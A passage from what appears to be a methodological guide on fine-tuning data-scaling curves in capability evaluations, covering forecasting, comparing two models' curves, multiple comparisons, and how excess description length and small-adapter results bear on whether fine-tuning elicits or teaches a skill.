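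The fitting algorithm alone can make a forecast much less accurate. Chang and colleagues used two methods to fit a power law with offset to the same accuracies on one set of film reviews. The average error was 0.8 points with non-linear least squares and 7.1 with gradient descent, presumably because gradient descent stopped short of the best parameters. Giving more weight to the larger training sizes reduced the errors to 0.4 and 5.2 points, respectively. This weighting makes sense for forecasts because the larger sizes are closer to the target size and their scores are usually less noisy.

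### Stating a forecast and its range

A forecast from a small evaluation can still be useful if the evaluator tests it on hidden sizes and limits how far it reaches. The following procedure does both:

1. Before fitting anything, choose the target size, the candidate formulas and the error that would change the decision.
2. Hide the largest sizes. For example, fit each formula to the runs on 16 to 256 examples and predict the score at 1,024.
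3. Compare the errors with those of two simple forecasts, an unchanged score and a straight line. Drop any formula that misses by much more than the noise can explain.
4. Refit the remaining formulas to all the runs, from many starting points, and calculate an interval for each.
5. Extend the forecast no further than the ratio tested in step 2, here a factor of four. Stop sooner if the formulas come to disagree by more than the error chosen in step 1.
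6. Report the widest interval, together with the model, data source, training recipe and scoring rule. A different recipe or source of examples needs a new forecast.

Step 3 removes only badly wrong formulas. A line fitted to the saturating curve's scores up to 256 examples overshoots the curve by 1.4 points at 1,024. With three runs per size, the noise in that comparison has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the line would usually pass. The limit in step 5 is a convention, because a curve can bend just beyond the last measured point. If the decision depends on a larger size, a few runs at that size would help more than a better formula.

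For the worked curves, the forecast would be an average score between 59% and 71% at 4,096 examples, given the same model, recipe, data source and test. This range includes the 62% scored at 1,024 examples, so the evaluator cannot rule out that four times as much data would bring no improvement.

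## Comparing the curves of two models, tasks or methods

Evaluators often compare two curves to find out, for example, whether a new model learns a dangerous task from fewer examples than its predecessor, or whether one fine-tuning method improves performance more than another with the same data. There are at least five ways to make the comparison, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Five measures that can disagree

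In this invented example, an evaluator fine-tunes two models on the same task, with three runs at each training-set size and a run-to-run spread of 2.5 points. The average scores lie on straight lines to keep the arithmetic simple. Human experts score 90% on the test, which the evaluator treats as the ceiling for both models.

| Examples | 0 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
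| Model A (%) | 50 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 65.0 |
| Model B (%) | 20 | 38.0 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

| Measure | Question it answers | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at 1,024 examples | Which model does better with this much data? | 65% | 62% | A |
| Examples needed to reach 62% | Which model needs less data for this score, and by what factor? | 256 | 1,024 | A, by a factor of 4 |
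| Slope per doubling | Which model gains more from further data? | 1.5 points | 4.0 points | B |
| Area under the curve (average score from 16 to 1,024, logarithmic axis) | Which model does better across the whole range of budgets? | 60.5% | 50.0% | A |
| Share of the gap between baseline and ceiling recovered at 1,024 | How much of the possible improvement has fine-tuning achieved? | 37.5% | 60% | B |

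Several of these results depend on the number of examples, target score or ceiling that the evaluator chose. Model A leads by 18 points at 16 examples but by only 3 points at 1,024. Model B needs 4 times as many examples as model A to reach 62%, but about 23 times as many to reach 56%. The share of the gap recovered is also less precise when the gap is small. An error of 3 points in the final score changes the share by 4 percentage points for model B and by 7.5 for model A, which has the smaller gap.

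A score of 60% can mean very different things on two tasks, so comparisons between tasks usually need the share recovered or an area scaled the same way. Two methods applied to one model start from the same baseline, which makes all five measures easier to interpret, provided both got equal tuning.

### Why example ratios are fragile

"Model B needs four times as much data" is easy to understand and bears directly on risk, but it is hard to measure. The evaluator has to read across from one curve to the other, and any error in a score becomes an error in the number of examples:

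error in doublings = error in points / slope per doubling

Model A's curve rises by 1.5 points per doubling of the data, so an error of 3 points in the score changes the estimated amount of data by two doublings, or a factor of 4 in either direction. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 16, given the measured ratio of 4. On model B's steeper curve, the same error changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.7.

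If the evaluator compares model B's average at 1,024 examples with model A's at 256, each from three runs, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 25. Fitting lines to all seven sizes narrows the interval to between 1.2 and 11, as calculated by Fieller's method, which allows for the uncertainty in the slope. With errors of this size, a large ratio can still be distinguished from 1, as the fiftyfold saving in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* was, but a ratio of 2 or 3 usually can't.

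On a plateau, the ratio is undefined. If model A stayed at exactly 62% from 256 examples upwards, and model B's final score were also 62%, then 256, 1,024 and 100,000 examples would all match it. Model A would never reach a higher target. Real measurements scatter around the plateau, so the calculation still produces a number, but it reflects noise. Fieller's interval shows the problem because it is unbounded when the slope is not significantly different from zero.

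Pretraining researchers often report such ratios for compute. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that its method of selecting training data gives a 2.1-fold saving in compute over an established dataset, which is barely more than one doubling. The estimate comes from curves fitted to over 500 models, far more than a fine-tuning evaluation can usually train.

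### Pretraining measured in fine-tuning data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a horizontal comparison to measure how much pretraining is worth. They trained some models on Python code from scratch and fine-tuned others on it after pretraining on ordinary text. If a pretrained model reaches a certain loss with D_F characters of Python, a model of the same size trained from scratch needs a larger number, D_F + D_T. They called the extra amount, D_T, the "effective data transferred" and found that it followed a power law:

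D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

N is the number of weights in the model, not counting those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, Hernandez and colleagues read off a D_T about 1,000 times as large as D_F. The fitted formula gives a little under 500 times, but a difference of a factor of two still looks like a good fit on axes that cover several orders of magnitude.

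The multiplier D_T/D_F shrinks as the fine-tuning data grows. Ten times as much Python reduces it by a factor of about 6.6, so no single ratio describes the value of pretraining. The formula also fails for larger datasets. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this partly to the plateau problem. The curves there lie almost on top of one another, so a small change in loss has a large effect on D_T. They also did little tuning, and on small datasets training ended before the learning rate finished its initial rise. All their results are for one target, Python.

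### Fitted exponents and joint fits

An evaluator might prefer to fit a power law with offset to each curve and compare the exponents. But the exponent and the remaining loss can compensate for each other, as they did in the forecasts. The first curve below is the saturating curve used there, with k again counting the doublings above 16 examples. The second has a much lower ceiling and twice the exponent, yet it is almost the same over the measured range:

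S = 76 − 25.9 × 2^(−0.15k)

S = 66.4 − 16.8 × 2^(−0.30k)

From 16 to 1,024 examples, the two curves differ by at most about half a point. If the evaluator fitted one model's scores with the first curve and another model's scores with the second, the second model would seem to learn twice as fast, even though the two models' scores were practically identical.

A different baseline can also make the same learning process look faster or slower. Suppose the error rate falls as 140/√(D + D₀) + 25, where D₀ is a head start measured in examples. Without a head start, the score rises from 40% to 70.6% between 16 and 1,024 examples, or 5.1 points per doubling. With a head start of 240 examples, it rises from 66.3% to 71.1%, or 0.8 points per doubling. The two curves have the same exponent and ceiling, but with a margin of one point, only the second curve's average gain per doubling is small enough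 to count as a plateau.

A joint fit reduces the first problem by making the curves share parameters. For two models tested on the same task, it might use a common exponent and a common remaining loss, and give each model i its own multiplier:

Lᵢ = Aᵢ / D^β + E

To reach the same loss, model B then needs (A_B/A_A)^(1/β) times as many examples as model A. Barnett fitted a formula of this kind to all 15 pretraining checkpoints together, with the multiplier falling as pretraining continued. With his fitted values for the invented encyclopedia, a model pretrained for 1,000 steps needs about 70 times as much fine-tuning data as one pretrained for 143,000 steps.

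That figure is very sensitive to β, because the formula raises the ratio of the multipliers to the power of 1/β. If β moves from one end of its 95% interval to the other while everything else stays fixed, the ratio goes from about 230 to about 30. (A proper interval would let all the parameters vary together.)

Fitting two curves with a common exponent and a common remaining loss also assumes that the ratio of the data they need is the same at every loss, but the multiplier that Hernandez and colleagues measured falls as data is added. Sharing these parameters across tasks is even harder to justify, because Barnett's fitted exponents for five datasets ranged from 0.059 to 0.228, and the remaining losses from 0.54 to 2.68.

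The evaluator should therefore check whether separate parameters fit clearly better than shared ones. In the example of models A and B, the slopes differ by 2.5 points per doubling, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 3.3, so a common slope would be wrong. To claim that two slopes are equal, the evaluator would need an equivalence test. Measuring a difference in slopes as precisely as a single slope takes twice as many runs per curve, or four times as many in total.

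### Using the same subsets, seeds and questions

A paired design can reduce the number of runs. Two models fine-tuned on the same 64 examples share the luck of that draw, so part of it cancels in the difference between their scores, as it does with nested subsets. For two runs with the same spread s and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference is

2 × s² × (1 − ρ)

If results within matched pairs have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference, as doubling the number of runs would. To get this benefit, the evaluator has to calculate the difference within each pair and estimate the error from the spread of those differences.

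Pairing leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, because three pairs provide only three differences. The multiplier for a 95% interval is therefore 4.30, compared with 2.78 for two independent groups of three runs. At a single training size, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation between paired runs is above about 0.58. If the evaluator pools the spread of the differences over seven sizes, with new subsets at each, a correlation of about 0.1 is enough.

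Test questions are the easiest thing to keep the same for both models, and there is rarely a reason to vary them. Using the same seed can put the training examples in the same order, but it can't give the models the same starting weights if their adapters have different shapes. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, explains that pretraining on identical items in the same order also requires the same tokenizer and maximum length, because each item is a long text joined from several documents. Fine-tuning usually avoids this problem as long as each example stays separate.

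Fine-tuning both models on the same single subset shows only which model did better with those examples, so the evaluator still needs several subsets to draw a conclusion about the whole data source.

### Data efficiency as an area

Je and Raffel define a task's data efficiency as the area under its scaled curve, which is the average scaled score over all budgets up to 5,000 examples. They scale scores so that 0 is the score before fine-tuning and 1 is the human score or the best observed score, whichever is higher. A value near 1 means a few examples are enough to reach the top score, and a value near 0 means fine-tuning raises the score little within 5,000 examples.

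Scaling the scores can reverse a comparison. In the example, model A has the larger unscaled area, but when the scores are scaled between each model's baseline and 90%, model B has the larger area, 0.43 compared with 0.26. The choice of axis also changes the areas. Je and Raffel's formula averages over every whole number of examples, so budgets above 2,500 get half of the total weight, but their experiments use a logarithmic axis. Changing from a logarithmic to a linear axis would cut model A's lead in unscaled area from 10.5 points to 6.4.

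They also replace any score that falls below an earlier one with the earlier score, since a practitioner could always keep the better model. This makes sense for choosing a budget, but it turns random scatter on a flat curve into a slow rise. A more basic problem is that the area, like the excess description length of Donoway and colleagues, reduces a whole curve to one number, so a plateau and a steady slope can get the same value. For example, an area of 0.5 can come from a curve that jumps to 0.5 at the start and stays there, or from one that climbs steadily from 0 to 1.

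The area is more useful for planning, because Je and Raffel can predict it without any fine-tuning runs on the new task:

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and find the 10% on which it is least confident.
2. Label 32 of these at random.
3. For each one, calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that example would push the weights.
4. Compare the directions of all pairs of gradients and take the median similarity. If the examples push in similar directions, the model probably needs fewer of them.
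5. Convert the similarity into an area with a straight line fitted to other tasks.

They tested the method on each of their 30 tasks, fitting the line to the other 29. The average error in the predicted area was 0.086, compared with 0.124 to 0.133 for three simpler predictors, such as the model's average confidence. On ten further tasks of different kinds, the error was 0.109. Each family of models needs its own straight line, and fitting it requires full curves for a set of tasks.

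An error of 0.086 in the area can change the estimated number of examples needed by about a factor of two. To turn an area into a curve, Je and Raffel use the function nᵖ, where n is the position on the scaled data axis and p is (1 − area)/area. If the logarithmic axis starts at one example, an area of 0.70 means that the model gets 90% of the way to its maximum with about 780 examples. If the area is off by 0.086, the estimate becomes about 330 or 1,340. The method still saves labelling effort. For a target of 90%, it led to about 700 unnecessary labels per task on average, compared with 2,600 for labelling all 5,000 examples at the start.

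### Fine-tuning every model before comparing them

One model can outscore another before fine-tuning because it is more capable or because it has seen more tasks like the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried to separate these explanations using 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Among models pretrained with the same amount of compute, those trained after November 2023 scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, than those trained earlier.

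They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because they had seen less of this kind of material.

A second experiment supports that explanation by showing that equal fine-tuning can remove nearly all of a lead that came from training on task data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data, which gave the copies a lead over the originals of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the lead fell to 0.6 points.

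It also made the results more orderly. For the older models, a straight line relating MMLU scores to the logarithm of pretraining compute explained 63% of the variance before fine-tuning and 95% after 64,000 examples. (These figures come from checkpoints within single runs, so they don't form a data-scaling curve.)

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the approach to 61 models and 24 tests. They tried the same three learning rates for every model and chose the best result on separate validation questions. On average, two tests ranked a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and about 88% of the time afterwards (Kendall's τ, a measure of rank agreement, rose from 0.52 to 0.76).

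The left-hand end of a data-scaling curve can largely reflect familiarity with the type of question, while the right-hand end better reflects the performance each model can reach. Comparing models after fine-tuning on the same large number of examples is therefore fairer than comparing them before fine-tuning. It does not show how many examples each model needed to reach that performance, which matters if the concern is an outsider with little data.

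The result can also depend on which training set the models share. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on 500 competition problems varied by more than 16 points across the four sources. If a source suits one model better than another, fine-tuning both on it creates a new bias, so a comparison with close results needs at least two sources.

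Wang and Heckel propose an alternative that needs no training set. The model first trains on a single labelled question, then on the unlabelled test questions, with a reward for matching its own majority answer. Changing the labelled question altered accuracy by less than one point. The method doesn't vary the number of examples, so it can check the height of a curve but can't replace the curve.

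### When the curves cross

The curves for models A and B have not crossed by 1,024 examples, but model B is gaining 2.5 points on model A with each doubling of the data. If both lines continued, model B would overtake model A at about 2,350 examples. The 95% interval for the crossing runs from about 1,100 to 9,100 examples, and allowing for the curves to bend would widen it further. Which model is better depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, so the evaluator should state the range of dataset sizes over which each model leads.

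Hernandez and colleagues observed that the curves for pretrained models and models trained from scratch crossed at their smallest model size, about 1 million weights. Pretraining helped when Python data was scarce, but above roughly 100 million characters the models trained from scratch did better. The researchers suggest that pretraining had left the weights less able to absorb new information, though they add that more tuning might have removed the effect.

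Noise alone can easily make two curves cross. If two models have the same true curve and the evaluator compares independent runs at seven sizes, there is a 98% chance that each model leads at least once. To establish a crossing, the evaluator has to choose a small size and a large size in advance, then show that one model is significantly ahead at the small size and the other is significantly ahead at the large size. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim requires both results to be significant.

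### Comparing many pairs

An evaluator who searches many pairs of curves for any difference needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Ten curves make 45 pairs. If all ten models were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce just over two "significant" differences on average. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.11%, and each comparison then needs about 2.1 times as many runs for the same chance of detecting a true difference.

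Holm's method protects against false alarms as well as the Bonferroni correction does and never finds fewer differences. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/45, the next against 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the evaluator only compares nine new models with one reference model, there are nine comparisons instead of 45, and the Bonferroni correction multiplies the number of runs needed by about 1.7.

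The 61 models in the study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt form 1,830 pairs on each test. If all the models were equal, more than 90 of those pairs would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. When Zhang and colleagues plot two rankings side by side, they make the rankings agree as closely as the confidence intervals allow, so that small chance reversals don't appear as disagreements.

An evaluator who tries all five measures on 45 pairs has 225 chances to find a difference, and as models A and B show, some measures may well favour the conclusion the evaluator prefers. Evaluators should therefore choose one measure, and the size, target score or ceiling it uses, before the runs start.

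## What a well-measured shape says about unlocked and taught skills

Even if an evaluator knew the true curve exactly, they could not tell from its shape whether fine-tuning elicited a skill or taught it. A model can learn some new skills from a handful of examples, and it can need hundreds to show a skill it already has.

### New skills that need few examples

A simple new rule can produce an early plateau. Suppose a company ends each product code with a check digit, calculated by adding up the other digits, adding 3, and keeping the last digit of the result. The model has never seen this rule, but if it can add, it may learn the rule from a few examples. The score then jumps and stays flat, as it would for a latent skill.

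A defender of the inference can reply that the examples supplied only the rule and the model supplied the addition. An early plateau would then show that the model had everything except one small piece. This is a weaker claim than "the model had the skill", but it is nearly as worrying, because anyone with a few examples can supply that piece. The difference matters mainly when the piece is hard to get, as a trade secret would be.

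A single example can also pick out one of many rules that the model already knows. Suppose a model can perform 1,000 operations on text, such as translating, sorting or counting, and the task is to do two of them in a fixed order. There are a million such pairs, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, which a written answer can easily carry. Fine-tuning on one example could therefore produce a combination that the model had never performed. Whether the model already "had" this skill depends on whether being able to do each step separately counts. But one example would probably not be enough if the model struggled to combine operations, so a jump in performance after one example is evidence that it could already combine them.

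Short answers make selection slower. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit on average, so it takes an average of at least ten to pick one rule out of 1,000 equally likely ones. A label's average information about the rule can't exceed the label's own entropy, which is its average surprise, because the mutual information between two quantities never exceeds the entropy of either. Donoway and colleagues write that a label can provide more than its entropy, which is wrong as a claim about averages. One very surprising label can carry many bits, but such labels are rare when the model's probabilities are accurate.

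### Old skills that need many examples

A model may need many fine-tuning examples to show a skill it already has. The clearest case is Greenblatt and colleagues' multiple-choice model, which needed a few hundred examples to recover most of such a skill. This is only partly because each answer carries little information. A choice among four options carries up to 2 bits, so 100 answers could in principle identify one rule among 2²⁰⁰. Fine-tuning is far less efficient than that, perhaps because a model can also lower its training loss by memorising the answers.

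Evaluators can often avoid this problem by training on full written solutions, which unlocked Greenblatt and colleagues' other models almost at once. But some tasks have no written solution to imitate, and for others nobody can write a good one. Slow improvement when training on labels alone is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the skill.

A task may also combine parts the model knows with parts it doesn't. In this invented example, 60% of the test questions are of a familiar kind, and the model answers 90% of these correctly after four examples. The other 40% cover 200 equally common situations that are new to the model, and it learns each one the first time that situation appears in the training set.

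| Examples | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from familiar questions | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Points from new situations | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 16.0 | 34.8 |
| Total score (%) | 54.3 | 55.3 | 58.8 | 70.0 | 88.8 |

Between 4 and 16 examples, the slope is half a point per doubling, which looks like the plateau of an elicited skill. Between 256 and 1,024, it is more than nine points, which looks like teaching. Each conclusion is right about only part of the test. If the evaluator can sort the questions by topic in advance, separate curves for each topic show which conclusion applies to which questions.

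Rare parts of a skill are easy to miss in the average loss. Donoway and colleagues show that if a rule lowers the loss by Δ on a share π of the test questions, learning it lowers the average loss by only π × Δ. A rule that lowers the loss by 2 bits on 5% of the questions therefore lowers the average by 0.1 bits. If that 5% contains the step that makes an attack work, the average can look flat while the model is still learning the part that matters most.

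The parts may also depend on one another. If an attack takes five steps and the model knows only four, the attack fails until the model learns the fifth, so the curve resembles one for a skill the model lacks entirely. An evaluator who suspects this can explain the missing step in every prompt and measure the curve again. If the score now jumps after a few examples, the model probably knew the other four steps before fine-tuning. The risk then depends on how easily an outsider could get the same explanation.

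### Measuring the information that training adds

These objections all arise because the number of examples is a crude measure of how much a model had to learn. Donoway and colleagues try to measure the information directly, in bits. They derive their excess description length (EDL) from a coding problem. A sender and a receiver have the same n questions and identical copies of a model, and the sender has to transmit the correct answers. After each answer, both train their copies on it identically. If the model gives the next answer a probability of p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is also the model's loss on that answer. Answers therefore take fewer bits to send as the model improves.

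The calculation has four steps:

1. Before training on each new example, record the model's loss on it.
2. Add up the n recorded losses. If training makes several passes, only the first pass counts.
3. Finish training, measure the average loss on new test examples, and multiply it by n.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the sum in step 2.

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_final

Here ℓᵢ is the recorded loss on example i, and L_final is the finished model's test loss. The subtraction removes whatever the finished model still can't predict. If the answers are random, a model that guesses sensibly has the same loss before and after training, and the EDL is zero.

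The next table gives invented losses, in bits, for two models that start equally badly. Each makes one pass over ten examples.

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Final test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill present | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skill absent | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

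For the model that has the skill, the recorded losses add up to 9.1 bits. Ten times the final test loss is 5 bits, so the EDL is 4.1 bits. For the model that lacks the skill, the losses add up to 28.2 bits and ten times the final test loss is 12 bits, so the EDL is 16.2 bits.

We can see how the EDL changes with training set size by assuming that training had stopped earlier and that the test loss at that point equalled the recorded loss on the next example.

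| Training examples | Skill present: total (bits) | Skill present: per example | Skill absent: total (bits) | Skill absent: per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.90 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.82 | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 16.2 | 1.62 |

At five examples the two models have almost the same EDL, but the per-example value is falling for one and rising for the other. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to distinguish elicitation, where the value falls throughout, from teaching, where it rises for a phase. They also expect elicitation to take little information relative to the improvement it brings. Here the model with the skill absorbs 4.1 bits and its loss per question falls by 3.5 bits, while the other model absorbs four times as much and its loss falls by only 2.8 bits.

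### The rise and fall in the coupon-collector model

The predicted rise comes from the coupon-collector model of an absent skill. To calculate the EDL, Donoway and colleagues give the model credit for each of the K pieces separately, instead of only once it has seen them all. A question costs L_low if the model has seen the relevant piece and Δ bits more if it hasn't. After n examples, the test loss is about

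L(n) = L_low + Δ × e^(−n/K)

This is an exponential approach to a floor, the same curve that Hutter's and Novikov's model gives for equally common situations. The per-example EDL is

EDL/n = Δ × (K/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 pieces, the value is 0.18 × Δ after 50 examples and 0.26 × Δ after 100. It peaks at 0.30 × Δ near 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83% of the pieces, and falls to 0.12 × Δ by 800. Early on, almost every example adds a new piece, but the finished model still fails most questions, so little of what it has learned shows in its test results. Near the peak, the model can use most of what it has learned. Later examples mainly repeat pieces it already has.

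In general, the peak comes at about 1.8 × K examples, so an evaluator can miss it by starting with too large a training set. If a narrow skill has 20 pieces, all new to the model, the value peaks at about 36 examples. Between runs on 64 and 128 examples, it falls from 0.26 × Δ to 0.15 × Δ, and the evaluator sees only the signature of elicitation. A small, uniform skill that training taught from scratch can thus be mistaken for a latent one, as it can on an ordinary score curve.

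### Where the signature fails

Donoway and colleagues do not work out the following cases, and the calculations are not theirs, but they start from the same definition. Consider one pass over the data with one example per update, and assume that the loss after n examples is the same as in a separate run on n examples. Each recorded loss is then, on average, a point on the loss curve L(n). The per-example EDL is the average height of the curve so far minus its current height:

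EDL/n ≈ (1/n) × ∫₀ⁿ L(t) dt − L(n)

For a power law with offset, L(n) = A/n^β + E with β between 0 and 1, the offset cancels and the result is

EDL/n ≈ A × n^(−β) × β/(1 − β)

This per-example value falls as n grows both under a power law, where the model keeps learning, and on a plateau, so the speed of the fall is more informative than the fall itself. When β is 0.15, each doubling of the data lowers the value by about 10%, but once learning has stopped completely, each doubling halves it. The difference is easier to see in the total EDL, which grows by about 80% per doubling in the same power-law case and stays constant on the plateau.

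If the loss curve is log-linear, falling by b each time n grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), the per-example EDL equals b at every size. It can rise only if the loss is falling faster, on a logarithmic axis, than it did on average over the earlier examples. The proposed signature of teaching therefore detects a slow start followed by a steeper stretch, like the early phase that Lin and colleagues found in fine-tuning loss, but misses the steady improvement that evaluators usually take as the sign of a taught skill.

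Under these assumptions, the EDL also contains no information that the loss curve lacks. With several passes, the EDL partly reflects how much the later passes helped, because the finished model has trained far more than the model that produced the recorded losses.

Noise is a further problem, because step 3 multiplies the final loss by n. At n = 1,000, an error of 0.01 bits in that loss becomes an error of 10 bits in the EDL, which would hide the 4.1 bits that the model with the skill absorbed in the ten-example table. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 bit across test examples, a test set of 1,000 examples gives an error of about 0.03 bits in the average, or 32 bits in the EDL. Reducing that to 1 bit would take a million test examples. The recorded losses add more noise. A measured EDL can therefore separate a skill that takes thousands of bits from one that takes a few dozen, but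 it can hardly show the exact shape of the curve for an elicited skill.

The training recipe also affects the EDL. If each update uses 32 examples, the first 32 recorded losses all come from the untrained model. For the model with the skill in the table, runs on 1, 2 and 4 examples would then give per-example values of 3.0, 3.4 and 3.5 bits. This rise is the pattern expected for a taught skill, even though the skill is latent. Donoway and colleagues warn that a low learning rate at the start has a similar effect on the sum of recorded losses. Training for too long lowers the EDL, and can make it negative, because it raises the final test loss. An evaluator who used the many-pass recipe of Kopiczko and colleagues might therefore get a negative EDL, which implies that the model lost information, even though it got better at the task.

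### What the EDL experiments found

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The experiments behind Donoway and colleagues' theory used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter TinyStories model. As the training set grew, the EDL per token fell steadily for elicited skills but rose at first for taught skills.

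The strongest evidence is the experiment in which the model was first taught a prerequisite skill in another notation. This reduced the information that the target task required and turned the rising pattern into a falling one. Because the experimenters deliberately changed what the model knew beforehand, the experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge affects the signature. It is weaker evidence that prior knowledge can be inferred from the signature, since other things could produce the same pattern. A fair test of that inference would have to include narrow new skills with few pieces, and the coupon-collector formula suggests that some of these would look elicited.

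Shuffling the correct answers at random reduced the EDL to almost zero, which shows that memorising answers doesn't register as a general skill on this measure. We can't use this test to judge how well the EDL separates elicitation from teaching, because random answers leave no general skill to elicit or teach.

Donoway and colleagues also report that adapters can store taught skills more densely than elicited ones. The EDL above which adapters did clearly worse than full fine-tuning was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight for elicited skills and more than 1 bit for taught ones. They have no theory that predicts these thresholds. If the thresholds hold on other models, an evaluator could shrink the adapter step by step and note the density at which performance drops. This would give a second sign of whether a skill was elicited or taught, independent of the shape of the data-scaling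 curve.

### Twenty-nine examples and three model sizes

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same 29 worked solutions, which were reasoning traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model improved substantially, but the two smaller ones hardly improved or even got worse. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially when training changed only a rank-1 adapter, which has 0.03% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. This is evidence against the explanation that the larger model improved more simply because it has more weights for training to change.

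They conclude that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. The adapter result makes this more plausible, but it doesn't rule out that larger models are better at learning new things from few examples. The 29 traces may also hold more information than their number suggests. If each has 5,000 tokens and each token carries about one bit, the set contains about 145,000 bits, much more than a simple new method would require.

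The result for the smaller models doesn't show that they lacked the skill. They may have been in a slow early phase of learning, or traces from a much stronger model may have suited them badly. The study used only one training size, so it can't distinguish these explanations. It also reports that the smaller models' validation loss improved even though their reasoning did not, so an EDL calculated over the whole trace would probably have been positive for them, reflecting better prediction of the text rather than better problem-solving.

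### Does post-training mostly elicit?

The results on small adapters belong to a wider dispute about post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes fine-tuning. One side holds that post-training mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues proposed a strong version of this view, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, when they introduced LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen examples for training a chatbot. According to this hypothesis, a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, post-training mainly teaches style, and a small number of examples is enough to reach the best performance on a task.

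Experiments that train very few weights support the view that fine-tuning unlocks skills the model already has. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) report that rank-1 changes to the original weights can elicit most of the new capabilities of reasoning models. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of randomly chosen weights recovered 95% of the performance gap between the original and the fully fine-tuned model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) question whether even a rank-1 adapter is necessary in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*.

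The argument from small adapters is strong because it strictly limits how much information training can add. Thirteen 32-bit numbers can hold at most 416 bits, so if training changes nothing else, everything beyond that must come from the original model. A complex skill could not fit in 416 bits, but a simple new rule could, so success with a small adapter, like success with few examples, does not rule out that training taught the model such a rule.

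Raghavendra and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can teach skills. They used GPT-4o to classify the errors their Llama 3 models made in mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Format errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 examples for mathematics and 2,700 for multi-step reasoning.

They also found a weakness in the earlier evidence for saturation, which came largely from judges comparing chatbot answers. A model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems, and one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time. A curve based on such judgements could flatten as soon as the model learned the right style.

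This refutes the claim that a few examples always bring out the best performance, but it doesn't show that the later examples taught new reasoning. Training may instead make a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". In another of their experiments, for example, they asked Llama-3-8B about 100 news events from after its training data ended, and it got 8% of the direct questions right. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained no news from that period, it got 32%. Since the fine-tuning supplied none of the answers, the gain must have come from better use of what the model could already do, including guessing.

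### The argument from reachable behaviours

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the set of behaviours that the original model can produce within a realistic budget its "accessible support". Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more probable, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to the set. The definition needs a budget because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so almost any behaviour would otherwise count as accessible.

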